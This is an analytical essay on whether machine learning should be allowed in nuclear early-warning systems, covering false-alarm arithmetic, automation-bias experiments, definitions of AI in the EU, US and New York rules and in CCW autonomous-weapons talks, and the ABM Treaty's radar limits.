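This would work well for a radar watching ships but probably badly for nuclear warning, because the method assumes that targets are about as common in use as they were in training. Suppose 10% of the training examples were targets, but half of the signals in use are. Even if the detector classified every signal correctly, the basic version of the method would estimate its error rate at 40%. During a mass attack, crews using a monitor of this kind could therefore get a warning that the detector had failed when it was working perfectly.

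This test did not include a classical detector, so it says little about which kind of software degrades faster.

### Training data for an attack nobody has seen

At a debate in Washington in January 2025, Paul Scharre, who led the working group that set Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons, asked, "What is the training data set we have for nuclear war?" According to Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* (2025), he pointed out that self-driving cars still crash despite abundant data. He expected an AI system to do well in peacetime and then fail in a crisis unlike anything in its training data. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group, makes the same argument about early warning.

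The argument is strong, but it applies more to some steps than to others. For detection, governments have recorded many missile tests, and a missile's hot exhaust is much the same in an attack as in a test. The surroundings would probably differ, because hundreds of missiles might rise close together, with decoys, jamming and perhaps nuclear explosions that disturb the sensors. Classification has a similar gap. Attack assessment has no positive examples, and a program that always answered "no attack" would have been right every day since 1960. A developer who trained a model on that record would have no way to tell whether the model was more useful than that program.

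Developers can fill the gap with simulation. *Advanced Prediction of Hypersonic Missile Trajectories with CNN-LSTM-GRU Architectures* (2025), for example, recommends high-fidelity flight simulations as training data for a network that predicts the paths of very fast, manoeuvring missiles. But a simulator contains only what its developers thought to include. Engineers in 1960 had not thought of the moon, so they would have left it out of a simulator too. If the simulator also supplies the test data, a good result shows only that the network has learned the simulator.

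Experts must label real radar recordings, because the echoes mean nothing to an untrained eye. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Learning Framework for Deep-Learning-Based Radar Target Detection*, regard some wrong labels as inevitable. Weak echoes are the hardest to label. The paper describes how networks tend to learn the correctly labelled examples first and then memorise the wrongly labelled ones. Under certain assumptions about how the mistakes arise, it proves that a different training penalty cancels this effect.

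Early-warning labels may also carry over the blind spots of the old software. A government knows exactly when it launched its own test missiles, but it may know about a foreign launch only because its warning system detected it. If the old software missed a launch, the recording goes into the archive as noise, and a network trained on the archive learns to ignore such launches. Intelligence from other sources could correct some of these labels, but probably not all.

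New hardware also makes the archive less useful. *Rethinking Generalizable Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) identifies sensor type as one of the main causes of distribution shift in infrared images. Each new generation of satellites would start with little data of its own, so developers would have to rely on recordings from the old satellites or on simulation. Written rules also need adjustment for a new sensor, but an engineer can do much of that from its specifications.

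Finally, these tests lack an opponent who studies the detector and tries to deceive it. Decoys and jamming can also fool classical software, but a learned detector's weaknesses are harder to list in advance because it may respond to features that no engineer chose.

Legacy automation has never faced a nuclear attack either, so its advantage over machine learning is narrower than Scharre's question might suggest. Gravity affects a missile's path the same way in war and peace, so a rule based on that path needs no wartime examples. A hand-set threshold for solar glare isn't based on a similar physical constant, and nobody knows how it would perform with many explosions in the sky.

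### Ten false alarms a year and no true ones

Suppose a warning system registers 10,000 harmless events a year that its software must dismiss, such as test launches, space launches and glare. The number is illustrative but reasonable, since six to 20 missiles in an uneventful shift, at three shifts a day, would come to about 6,600 to 21,900 a year. If the software wrongly reports an attack in one of every 1,000 events, it produces ten false alarms a year. Since no attack takes place, every alarm its operators see is false.

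Even if an attack is possible, true alarms remain a tiny share of all alarms. If an attack happens once in 1,000 years and the software catches it 99% of the time, there would be about 10,000 false alarms for each true one. A developer could correctly advertise this software as 99.9% accurate on harmless events and 99% accurate on attacks.

Lowering the error rate to one in 100,000 would reduce false alarms to one every ten years, but it is hard to prove that a detector meets that rate. Developers would need about 300,000 harmless events under the sample-size rule of Tong and colleagues. Collecting them would take 30 years, and the government would have replaced the satellites by then.

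Dual phenomenology is an easier way to reach a low false alarm rate. If the satellite software and the radar software each err once in 1,000 events, and their errors are independent, both will err on the same event only once in a million. At 10,000 events a year, that reduces false alarms from ten a year to one in 100 years. But if the radar software also errs on one in ten of the events that the satellite software gets wrong, the combined system gives one false alarm a year, 100 times as many as with independent errors.

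Learned components could make satellite and radar warnings less independent. In their work on sea clutter, Zang and colleagues warn that two networks with the same design and training data may make the same mistakes when conditions change, and their agreement then hides the error. Satellite and radar networks would be less prone to this because they have different inputs. But if one contractor trained both on the same simulated attacks, both would learn the simulator's mistakes.

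#### The case for a learned filter

The same arithmetic can also support machine learning. If a written rule errs once in 1,000 events and a learned filter once in 5,000, then at 10,000 events a year the filter cuts false alarms from ten a year to two, and a ban on learned components would cause eight extra. Some improvement is plausible, because in the infrared tests the better networks had clearly fewer false alarms than filters that found as many targets.

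Two more arguments for the filter concern time. In the Washington debate, Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official, argued that every minute spent working out what is happening leaves one less for the decision, so she wanted computers to recognize patterns and calculate flight paths as fast as possible. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) likewise accepts that AI in early warning could give leaders more time to de-escalate, but warns of false positives. An article in War on the Rocks suggests that an algorithm could also encourage restraint by giving leaders compelling evidence that an alert was false.

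Computers have calculated flight paths since 1961, so Mineiro's argument is weaker for that step. A faster classifier saves seconds, while the crews' assessment takes minutes. The program suggested in War on the Rocks would be valuable if it worked, but if it could persuade leaders not to respond to a false alarm, it could also persuade them not to believe a real one. With no attacks on record, nobody could measure how often that would happen.

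The same gap affects any filter that removes false alarms. The filter might also remove real launches, and the annual statistics would still look excellent. In a large attack, the detector would have hundreds of missiles to detect, so missing one in ten would hardly matter if the misses were independent. But under distribution shift the misses might well be correlated, because all the missiles would fly through the same unfamiliar conditions.

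Fewer false alarms can also make people more willing to believe the next one, as Podvig argued about the American system. Suppose the old software gives ten false alarms a year, and crews and leaders believe one in 1,000 of them. They then believe one false alarm every 100 years, on average. If a learned filter gives only two false alarms a year, but people trust it enough to believe one in 100, they believe one every 50 years, which is twice the old rate. Experiments with operators can partly answer whether people's trust would grow that much.

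### Who follows wrong advice

Automation bias is excessive reliance on automated advice, and algorithm aversion is unjustified distrust of it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) looked for both in a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified aircraft with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. In the version published in 2024, people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice, while people with a little knowledge relied on it too much. This overreliance levelled off among those who knew the most.

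The earlier survey was conducted in 2022 and had no military sample. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated its experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants checked the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail against a guide to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. They did five practice rounds and then ten real ones, with a limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds the participant answered, received advice and could then change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI system or a human, whether it had been extensively tested or was still being tested, and whether the advice was right.

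In the easier rounds with an AI adviser, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice 3.9% of the time and the civilians 9.0%. These percentages seem to include rounds in which the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice only, the researchers estimate 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. These estimates are more useful for judging the danger of a wrong alert.

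Part of the gap may come from skill at the task. In the practice rounds the civilians were right 52% of the time, hardly better than guessing between two options, while the cadets were right 77% of the time. Someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice. The gap remained after the adjustment for practice scores, which should deal with most of this effect. The three years between the surveys are harder to adjust for. The researchers argue that most people's understanding of AI changed little in that time, which seems optimistic given that ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

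Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and they conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. The 45% figure is probably too high, because the analysis seems to have counted people who agreed with the AI as rejecting its advice. It includes 1,592 easier rounds with AI advice for the civilians and 516 for the cadets, close to the roughly 1,560 and 524 that the design should have produced. It therefore seems to cover almost all such rounds, including those in which the participant had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch.

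Aversion does occur in practice. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after overruling the ship's combat system, which had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. They also cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), who found more over-reliance on automation that was always highly accurate than on automation whose accuracy varied. That finding supports the worry about a better filter, because a warning classifier that crews had seen correctly dismiss thousands of test launches would be the kind of automation that people stop checking.

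Training might help. Vicente and Matute (2026) found that warning people about the risk of AI error made them less likely to adopt an AI system's biases. The cadets' results also suggest that training may help, but the researchers concede that they cannot prove training was the cause.

### Whether the word "AI" changes behaviour

The West Point experiment gives little support for the idea that operators trust machine learning more than other automation, which would add a behavioural reason to the engineering case for a rule that singles it out. Cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of rounds with an AI adviser and 6.1% with a human one, a difference that could easily be chance. What they were told about testing mattered much more, as they switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The young civilians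 barely reacted to either description, although both made a difference in the full sample of 9,000.

This suggests that, in a warning system, a certificate of testing could affect crews more than the word "AI" on a screen. It could also mislead them if the classifier had passed extensive tests only on peacetime data, because the certificate would be accurate but irrelevant on the first day of a war. A rule on testing would need to specify the conditions the tests covered.

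The experiment compared AI with a human analyst, but the distinction in early warning is between AI and older automation. Few available results concern that comparison. Langer (2022) argues more generally that the terms "automated system", "algorithm" and "artificial intelligence" may bring different pictures to mind and so change how people judge the same software.

*Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) provides more direct evidence from five studies with 1,167 participants who had money at stake. Participants used an algorithm's advice on financial or health care tasks more when it carried a "learning" label. The researchers present this as a benefit because algorithms often predict better than people. In a warning centre, the same label might lead crews to believe that the software was improving when its weights had stayed fixed since the last review.

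Such effects are a weak basis for a line between techniques. They depend on how a system is described, and a contractor can change the description without changing the software. A government worried about them could control what the display shows the operator, whichever technique the system uses. A better reason to single out learned components is that their errors can be plausible, as in the chatbot's report about the Chinese ship. A network trained on simulated attacks might falsely report an attack just as convincingly.

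### What the experiments leave out

Automation bias includes both following a wrong alert and failing to act because the software gave none. The West Point experiment measured only the first kind, because participants who received no advice had no chance to change their answer. For early warning, the largest omission is the second kind, which would occur if a learned filter discarded a real launch.

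The researchers also made the AI's advice wrong about half the time, whereas a warning crew might see a wrong classification once in months and a real attack never. Crews could become complacent because the software is nearly always right, or they could dismiss every alarm because every one so far has been false. An experiment with ten rounds cannot show which habit crews would form over years of shifts.

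The survey also differs from real warning work in its stakes and its participants. The cadets received a small course bonus for about 12 minutes' work, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. A crew member who believes that missiles are on the way may check more carefully than a student, or may think less clearly. Both are plausible, and surveys do not settle the question. Warning crews also work in teams, with written procedures and telephone lines to other sites. A colleague may notice a mistake that one person would miss, but a team that sees the same wrong display may become more certain together.

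Crews can also check an alert in ways that the participants could not. An article in War on the Rocks describes an apparently fictional operator at Buckley who compares each warning with the sensor's settings and raw data before he believes it. In the article, new machine-learning tools then arrive to handle the growing flow of information. Whether real operators could still make this check would depend on whether the new display showed the raw data. Researchers could test this fairly easily by giving one group of crews only the classifier's verdict and another group the verdict with the separate satellite and radar reports, then counting how many wrong verdicts each group caught.

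The best participants would be real crews working on realistic consoles. The test would have to show them convincing false attacks, so it should run on equipment with no connection to the live system. In November 1979, test data simulating an attack entered NORAD's live warning system and caused a false alarm.

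## How other rules have defined AI or limited sensors

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have had to separate AI from older software, diplomats have spent more than a decade trying to define autonomous weapons, and a Cold War treaty limited early-warning radars. None of these rules governs the software in today's nuclear warning systems. But their drafters also had to avoid covering too much or too little, and companies, critics and governments have since found many gaps in them.

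### The European Union's second attempt

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed an AI Act that defined AI as software that was developed with any technique on an attached list and produces outputs such as predictions or decisions. The list contained machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches such as expert systems, and "Statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods". Industry groups and several governments reasonably objected that the last item covered a large share of ordinary software. Engineers often describe the Kalman filter as a form of Bayesian estimation, so a tracking method from 1960 would have counted as AI.

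EU governments removed the statistical item in 2022, and the final 2024 Act defines AI without a list. Under Article 3(1), an AI system is a machine-based system with some degree of autonomy that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The system may adapt after deployment but doesn't have to. Recital 12, in the Act's preamble, excludes software "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

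"Infers" is vague because any detector infers something from its input. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explains that "infers how to" refers to the building phase, when developers use AI techniques to arrive at the system's rule. The legal test therefore depends on where the rule came from.

The Act's exclusion of human-written rules is also unclear, because the Act counts some of them as AI. Recital 12 covers machine learning as well as logic- and knowledge-based approaches, in which experts encode facts and rules and the software reasons from them. The Commission gives early expert systems for medical diagnosis as an example. It later places "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" outside the definition, but offers no test for telling the two apart. Lawyers could argue either way about whether a radar's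 hand-written rules for distinguishing missiles from satellites count as AI.

The Commission then describes four groups of software that fall outside the definition:

| Excluded group | Examples from the guidelines |
|---|---|
| Tools that improve mathematical optimisation | Machine learning that speeds up a weather simulation by approximating clouds or turbulence |
| Basic data processing | Sorting a customer database, charting sales, testing the statistical significance of a survey |
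| Classical heuristics | A chess program that scores positions by fixed rules |
| Simple prediction systems | Forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average |

Some of these exclusions are wider than the examples suggest. The first covers physics-based software that uses machine learning to estimate parameters for an established physical model, so it might exclude a tracker that uses a learned estimate of air resistance. The second covers hypothesis testing, which statisticians call the Neyman-Pearson method, though the Commission seems to have opinion polls in mind and excludes only software that does nothing more than test hypotheses.

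The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) objected to the guidelines as soon as they came out in February 2025. One of the three complaints in its *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) concerns logistic regression, which the Commission mentions in its paragraph on optimisation tools. ICCL argues that the method stays within the Act whenever it helps to make decisions about people, such as who qualifies for public assistance, because there it adjusts a decision-making model rather than merely speeding up a calculation. This is probably the better reading, but a company that wanted to avoid the Act could cite the same paragraph for the opposite conclusion. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter.

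The second complaint is that the Commission contradicts the Act. Under recital 12, software goes beyond basic data processing if it enables learning, reasoning or modelling. ICCL takes any one of the three to be enough. The Commission accepts that the excluded optimisation methods can infer but still classes them as basic data processing.

ICCL's third complaint, about the Commission's reasons, matters most for early warning. The Commission suggests that a system may count as basic data processing if people have used it "in consolidated manner for many years". ICCL replies that length of use should be irrelevant. The Commission's idea would exempt nearly all legacy automation at once, which would appeal to a state that wanted to protect its old radars. However, a neural network installed today would also stop counting as AI after enough years of service, and the false alarms of 1960 and 1979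 show that software that people regard as routine can misidentify the moon or a falling rocket body.

The Act's grandfathering clause is a better way to protect old systems. It mostly exempts operators of high-risk AI systems already in service on a cut-off date, which the guidelines give as 2 August 2026, from the new duties until someone significantly changes the system's design. The clause postpones these duties without changing the definition of AI. It is unclear whether retraining a classifier on a year of new data would count as a significant change.

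ICCL also criticizes the Commission for excluding any system whose performance "can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", even if it technically uses machine learning. Whether software counts as AI would then depend on how well a simpler method performs. In the simulated radar tests, one network beat cell averaging on strong echoes and lost to it on weak ones, so its legal status would depend on which echoes the regulator chose to test. A bad neural network would also escape the definition more easily than a good one, even though regulators should worry about the bad one.

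These faults do limited damage in the EU because being "AI" has few consequences by itself. The Commission says the vast majority of AI systems face no requirements under the Act. The duties apply mainly to particular uses, such as deciding on welfare claims. A fairly broad definition is therefore workable in the EU, but if a treaty banned "AI" from missile warning, the scope of the ban would depend entirely on how the treaty defined the term.

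European governments have not accepted this definition for their own armed forces. The Act does not apply to systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". It therefore does not restrict the software that France, the only nuclear-armed EU member, uses in its command system, whether or not that software meets the Act's definition of AI.

### "Only human-defined rules" in Washington

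The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells US federal agencies how to buy and use software. Its April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 starts from a broad definition of AI that Congress passed in 2018. That definition includes any artificial system that "performs tasks under varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight", which arguably describes a warning radar. OMB then excludes "systems whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". The exclusion first appeared in a 2024 memorandum under President Biden and the Trump administration kept it, so officials with quite different views on regulation seem to find it workable.

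OMB and the European Commission disagree about simple software. OMB says no system is too simple to count as AI, however few parameters it has and however little data its developers used. Neither body counts the rule 2x − 2 from detection theory as AI if an engineer derives it on paper. If a developer fits the same rule to examples with logistic regression, OMB counts it as AI, but a lawyer could use the Commission's guidelines to make at least two arguments that it isn't.

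OMB's approach is easier to apply because nobody has to judge whether a method is simple, old or mediocre, but it treats a rule with two fitted numbers the same as a network with billions. The word "only" also makes it unclear how to classify a threshold that an engineer reads off a chart of recorded noise, though that hardly matters for office software.

The OMB memorandum also does not apply to national security systems, a legal category that includes the command and control of military forces.

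### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 is usually cited as an example of a definition that was too narrow. Since July 2023, employers in the city who use automated tools to hire or promote people must have an independent auditor check the tools every year for race and gender bias. They must also publish the result and tell applicants about the tool.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for these documents from 391 employers and found 18 audit reports (4.6%) and 13 notices to applicants (3.3%). Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its software, so a missing audit may mean that the employer uses no such tool, has concluded that the law doesn't cover its tool, or is breaking the law. An outsider can't tell which, a condition the researchers call "null compliance". The study therefore doesn't show that more than 95% of employers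 broke the law.

The technical half of the law's definition is broad, covering tools derived from "machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence". City officials later specified that this means techniques in which "a computer at least in part identifies the inputs", their relative importance and other parameters. This is arguably the most usable wording in any of these laws, because the test is who chose the weights, and "at least in part" addresses mixed cases that "solely" and "only" leave open.

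The law is narrower about use, applying only if the tool's score serves to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the score alone, weights it more than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. A company whose recruiters consider the score alongside a CV and an interview can decide that the law doesn't require an audit.

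Weak enforcement probably made things worse. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, who called the city's enforcement "ineffective" and criticised its handling of complaints and its inaccurate compliance reviews. The students' figures can't separate the effects of scope and enforcement. Nearly all the audits that employers published reported impact ratios above 0.8, a common rule of thumb for discrimination, under which each group should be selected at least 80% as often as the group selected most often. Employers with worse results may have decided that the law didn't apply to them and not published their audits.

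A similar clause in a nuclear agreement would fail faster. Every government with a warning system can truthfully state that its crews assess the alerts, so a rule limited to software that replaces human judgement would cover almost nothing before the launch decision. Each government would also decide in secret whether the rule covered its software, and outsiders would have no public evidence to check, as students could with job advertisements.

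### Autonomous weapons and the air-defence problem

Any definition of autonomous weapons has to account for air defence, for much the same reason that a rule on nuclear warning has to account for legacy automation. Since the 1980s, Patriot batteries and the Phalanx guns on warships have been able to choose targets and fire without a further human decision, and the states that own them do not intend to give them up.

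*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes two definitions of autonomous weapons, one criticized as too broad and the other as too narrow. In submissions to the UN, the United States has described lethal autonomous weapons as systems that can "identify, select, and engage targets with lethal force" without further action by an operator. Critics complain that this may include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. Another influential definition, much like one China proposed in 2018, requires a system to expand its capabilities beyond human expectations without human intervention. Simmons-Edler and colleagues object that such thresholds exclude most weapons in or near service.

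They would instead single out weapons that use machine learning, under two conditions. The machine learning must be necessary for the system to work and must bring risks specific to AI, such as failing in surroundings unlike the training data. It must also contribute to decisions or advice on the use of lethal force, with or without human oversight. Because advice counts, a state could not use the loophole in New York's rule. The word "necessary" is a weakness, because a contractor who kept a classical classifier as a backup could argue that the learned one wasn't necessary, even if crews only ever looked at the learned one. Contractors would at least have a reason to keep a working backup.

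The Pentagon exempted its own air defences based on how they are used. Its directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to review most such weapons before development and again before fielding. Systems that defend a base or ship against sudden or massed attacks under human supervision don't need this review.

International talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers and landmines. On 4 September 2026 the group of government experts adopted a report by consensus. Paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons and other technology "operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" and of causing loss of life in doing so, with no action by its human operator. The description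 does not require machine learning. Nigeria's delegate welcomed an earlier version as "technologically neutral", according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

Before the adoption, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained that the words "is capable of" were meant to govern everything that follows, according to a United Nations transcript of the meeting. The characterisation does not depend on a system's intended purpose or primary function, so a state can't exclude a weapon from the definition by calling it defensive. The group considered proposals to use those criteria but did not adopt them.

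This definition seems to cover some existing air defences. It excludes weapons whose operators have chosen the specific target or group of targets, such as a fire-and-forget missile aimed at one tank. But the chair explained that the exclusion does not apply if people set only a category of targets and the system picks the objects within it. A Patriot battery in automatic mode picks any object that meets its stored criteria, and Patriots killed three allied airmen in 2003. Under this reading, the battery would be a lethal autonomous weapon system, although engineers wrote its classification rules by hand.

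Delegates never found wording that satisfied everyone. During the debate on 31 August, Ireland's delegate called the fire-and-forget exclusion a loophole, because an operator's judgement about a target becomes less reliable the longer and further the weapon travels. Germany wanted the characterisation to be "broader rather than too narrow". Ireland also opposed adding a reference to design, and thought it futile to seek watertight language, "if it even exists", before negotiations had begun.

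Some lawyers worry about how broad the adopted text is. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari notes that earlier drafts required "functionally integrated" components, which he takes to mean components that the weapon needs in order to work. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not qualify, because the battery can fire without it. The chair maintained that the new wording, "operating together," has the same meaning, but Sari doubts it. In a modern network, one sensor finds a target, another confirms it and a third unit fires, and these roles can change from one minute to the next. If a component only has to be capable of contributing, sensors that are not weapons may become parts of a weapon system, and states may have to review the sensors' legality as they would for a new weapon.

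Early-warning radars that pass tracks to missile interceptors are sensors of this kind. The condition about loss of life would probably exclude them, since the interceptors aim at unmanned warheads. Even so, a definition based on connections can extend from a weapon to the radar that supplies its tracks.

The definition's scope was easier to agree on because being covered has no consequences yet. The group's mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". Turkey's delegate joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations and that paragraph 25 is merely descriptive. She also stated for the record that the text does not rule out autonomous functions within limits a person has authorised, including for self-protection. This reading gives a state one way to keep its air defences without naming them in the definition.

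States remained far apart on what the rules should require. At the preparatory meeting for the review conference, Russia's delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced through last-minute changes and the deletion of important paragraphs. In March, the United States had rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). The number of states that wanted to start negotiations on the basis of the draft grew from over 40 to over 70 during that week. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) considers the final text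 less substantial than the talks deserved but a sufficient basis for a treaty.

The review conference did not start those negotiations. On 20 November 2026, it extended the experts' drafting work to 2028 and left it to them to recommend whether the result should be legally binding, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The CCW decides by consensus, so any state that prefers the present situation can block a change. After more than a decade, governments have agreed on a description of the weapons but not on any duty that depends on it.

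### How the 1972 treaty limited radars

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972, is the closest precedent for a rule on early-warning systems. Each side wanted to stop the other from building a nationwide missile defence, because a country that felt safe from retaliation might be readier to attack. But both wanted to keep their warning radars, and a large radar that detects incoming missiles can also help guide interceptors. The drafters therefore had to allow radars for warning while preventing the use of nearly the same hardware for missile defence.

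The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty set limits that each side could check by satellite. Under Article VI, neither side could in future build an early-warning radar except "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". A radar on the border can detect an attack early, but it is poorly placed to manage a defence of the interior, because incoming warheads soon pass behind it and an attacker can destroy it first.

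The second limit was on a radar's potential, which an agreed statement defined as its average transmitted power in watts multiplied by its antenna area in square metres. The two sides agreed not to build any phased-array radar with a potential above three million, except at permitted missile defence and early-warning sites or for space tracking and treaty verification.

The product comes from the physics of searching the sky. A larger antenna forms a narrower beam, which concentrates the power on a smaller spot, but the radar then needs more beam positions to cover the same area and has less time for each. These two effects cancel out, so the energy received from a target is proportional to the total power sent out times the area that collects the echo, and it falls with the fourth power of the distance.

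Each antenna face of a PAVE PAWS radar transmits about 145 kilowatts on average and has an area of roughly 384 square metres. The product is about 56 million watt-square metres, more than 18 times the limit, so the United States could build such radars only under one of the exceptions. Because range grows with the fourth root of this product, a radar 18 times over the limit can detect targets only about twice as far away as one that just meets it. The limit did not need great precision, because an error of 20% in the estimated power would change the estimated range by less than 6%.

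#### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In 1983 American satellites photographed a large phased-array radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in central Siberia. It stood hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east, across thousands of kilometres of Soviet territory. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of breaking the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and suspected that the radar had a role in missile defence.

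The Soviet government replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the agreed statement allowed anywhere. This exception was the only part of the rule that depended on purpose, and it kept the dispute going for six years. American officials pointed out that the radar looked like other Soviet warning radars and faced a direction better suited to detecting missiles from submarines in the north Pacific than to tracking satellites. Members of Congress visited the unfinished site in 1987, but the visit could not prove what the radar's computers would eventually do. In October 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar violated the treaty. The Soviet Union dismantled it before it ever operated.

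Later accounts suggest that the Krasnoyarsk radar was an ordinary warning radar, which Soviet planners had put inland because building in the far north was more expensive. If so, the Americans misjudged its purpose, though its location still violated the ABM Treaty. A rule based on location will sometimes prohibit a harmless radar, but the two governments accepted this because they could check compliance.

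The treaty also led to a dispute over upgrades. The ban applied to radars built "in the future", so the old radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England could stay, although neither is on the edge of American territory. When the United States replaced them with phased arrays, the Soviet government protested that these were new radars in forbidden places. American officials called the work a permitted modernisation. In 1985 the Soviet side offered to stop building at Krasnoyarsk if the United States gave up both upgrades, but it refused. Any agreement that exempts existing warning software would need to define when an upgrade becomes a new system.

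A separate dispute concerned technology that didn't exist in 1972. The treaty described a missile defence as "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. In 1985 the Reagan administration argued that the United States could therefore develop and test defences based on newer technologies, such as lasers in space. Leading senators and several of the original negotiators rejected this reading, and the Clinton administration formally returned to the stricter one in 1993. A nuclear agreement that listed today's machine-learning techniques would invite similar arguments. The United States left the treaty in 2002 to build missile defences, after its definitions had lasted 30 years.

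### Why software has no power-aperture product

A radar's power, area, location and direction were good stand-ins for the capabilities negotiators cared about because the physics of radar linked the two. No government could build a radar that searched the sky well with a low power-aperture product. Nothing similar links a warning program's measurable properties to whether people wrote its rules or it learned them from data.

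Computing power is the nearest candidate for a dividing line. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its developers used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. That threshold can identify the largest chatbots, which need data centres that satellites can see. Training the 153-number radar network on 10,000 examples, with 100 passes through the data, takes about a billion operations, ten quadrillion times fewer than the threshold. A laptop can do that in seconds, and a threshold low enough to cover the network would also cover most of the world's software.

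Software can also change too quickly for inspectors to catch. American satellites found the Soviet Union's Krasnoyarsk radar several years into construction but still years from completion, so the United States had time to object before the radar could be used. A contractor can replace a hand-written classifier with a learned one overnight, and put the old one back before an inspection, without changing the antenna, power supply or building. When the US Air Force turned Thule, Fylingdales and Beale into Upgraded Early Warning Radars, much of the work was on electronics and computers indoors.

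Watching a warning system's behavior would tell a foreign government little about whether it uses machine learning. The government sees only whether the other side reacts to a launch, and a rule written by hand and one fitted to data will usually give the same reaction to a test missile. The two rules differ in unfamiliar cases, which are rare.

The public can see some signs of a learned component, but only because governments publish them. In September 2026, anyone could read the Defense Innovation Unit's call for a threat "synthesis engine", but the United States could classify the next call. Russia and China release far less about their warning systems. A state cannot hide or alter an antenna several storeys high, but to find out where a rule came from, an inspector would need the developers' training data, test results and version history. The state that owns the radar keeps those records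 and could withhold or alter them.

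## What nuclear-armed states have said and voted

At least five of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised to keep people in control of some part of nuclear decision-making. The promises begin to apply at different points between the sensor and the launch order, and none of them defines AI.

### How far up the chain the pledges reach

| Pledge | Who made it | What people must control |
|---|---|---|
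| Joint paper for the 2022 review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | France, United Kingdom, United States | "All actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| Blueprint of the Seoul summit on military AI, September 2024 | 60 states, without China | The same actions, in nearly the same words |
| Meeting of presidents Biden and Xi in Lima, November 2024 | China, United States | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
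| US defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025 | US Congress | The steps that carry out the president's decision |
| Statement to the UN, November 2025 | India | The decision to use nuclear weapons |

The French, British and American pledge covers early warning only through the word "informing". Satellite alerts, radar tracks and impact predictions all inform a president's decision, so on paper the pledge applies to them. But none of the three governments has listed the actions it considers critical. If automatic detection counts as critical, the United States was in breach on the day it made the pledge, because radars have detected missiles automatically since 1961. The three governments could reply that detection is not critical, but that would be odd, since the president gets no information about a launch that the software misses. More likely, they count the crew's later check of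 the alert as human control. On that reading the pledge is easy to keep, because the same crew could also check alerts from a neural network.

Britain depends on American satellites for much of its warning, so it has the extra difficulty of making a promise about software that the US government writes and can change.

American officials and lawmakers have since concentrated on the decision to use nuclear weapons and how it is carried out. In his 2025 testimony, General Cotton of US Strategic Command wanted humans to have the final say over nuclear use but AI to be used in earlier steps, and he evidently saw no conflict with the 2022 pledge. The authorization act that Congress passed in December 2024 makes it US policy that AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards, including the checks on whether an order is genuine and the need for human action in carrying out the president's decision. The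 provision does not mention early warning.

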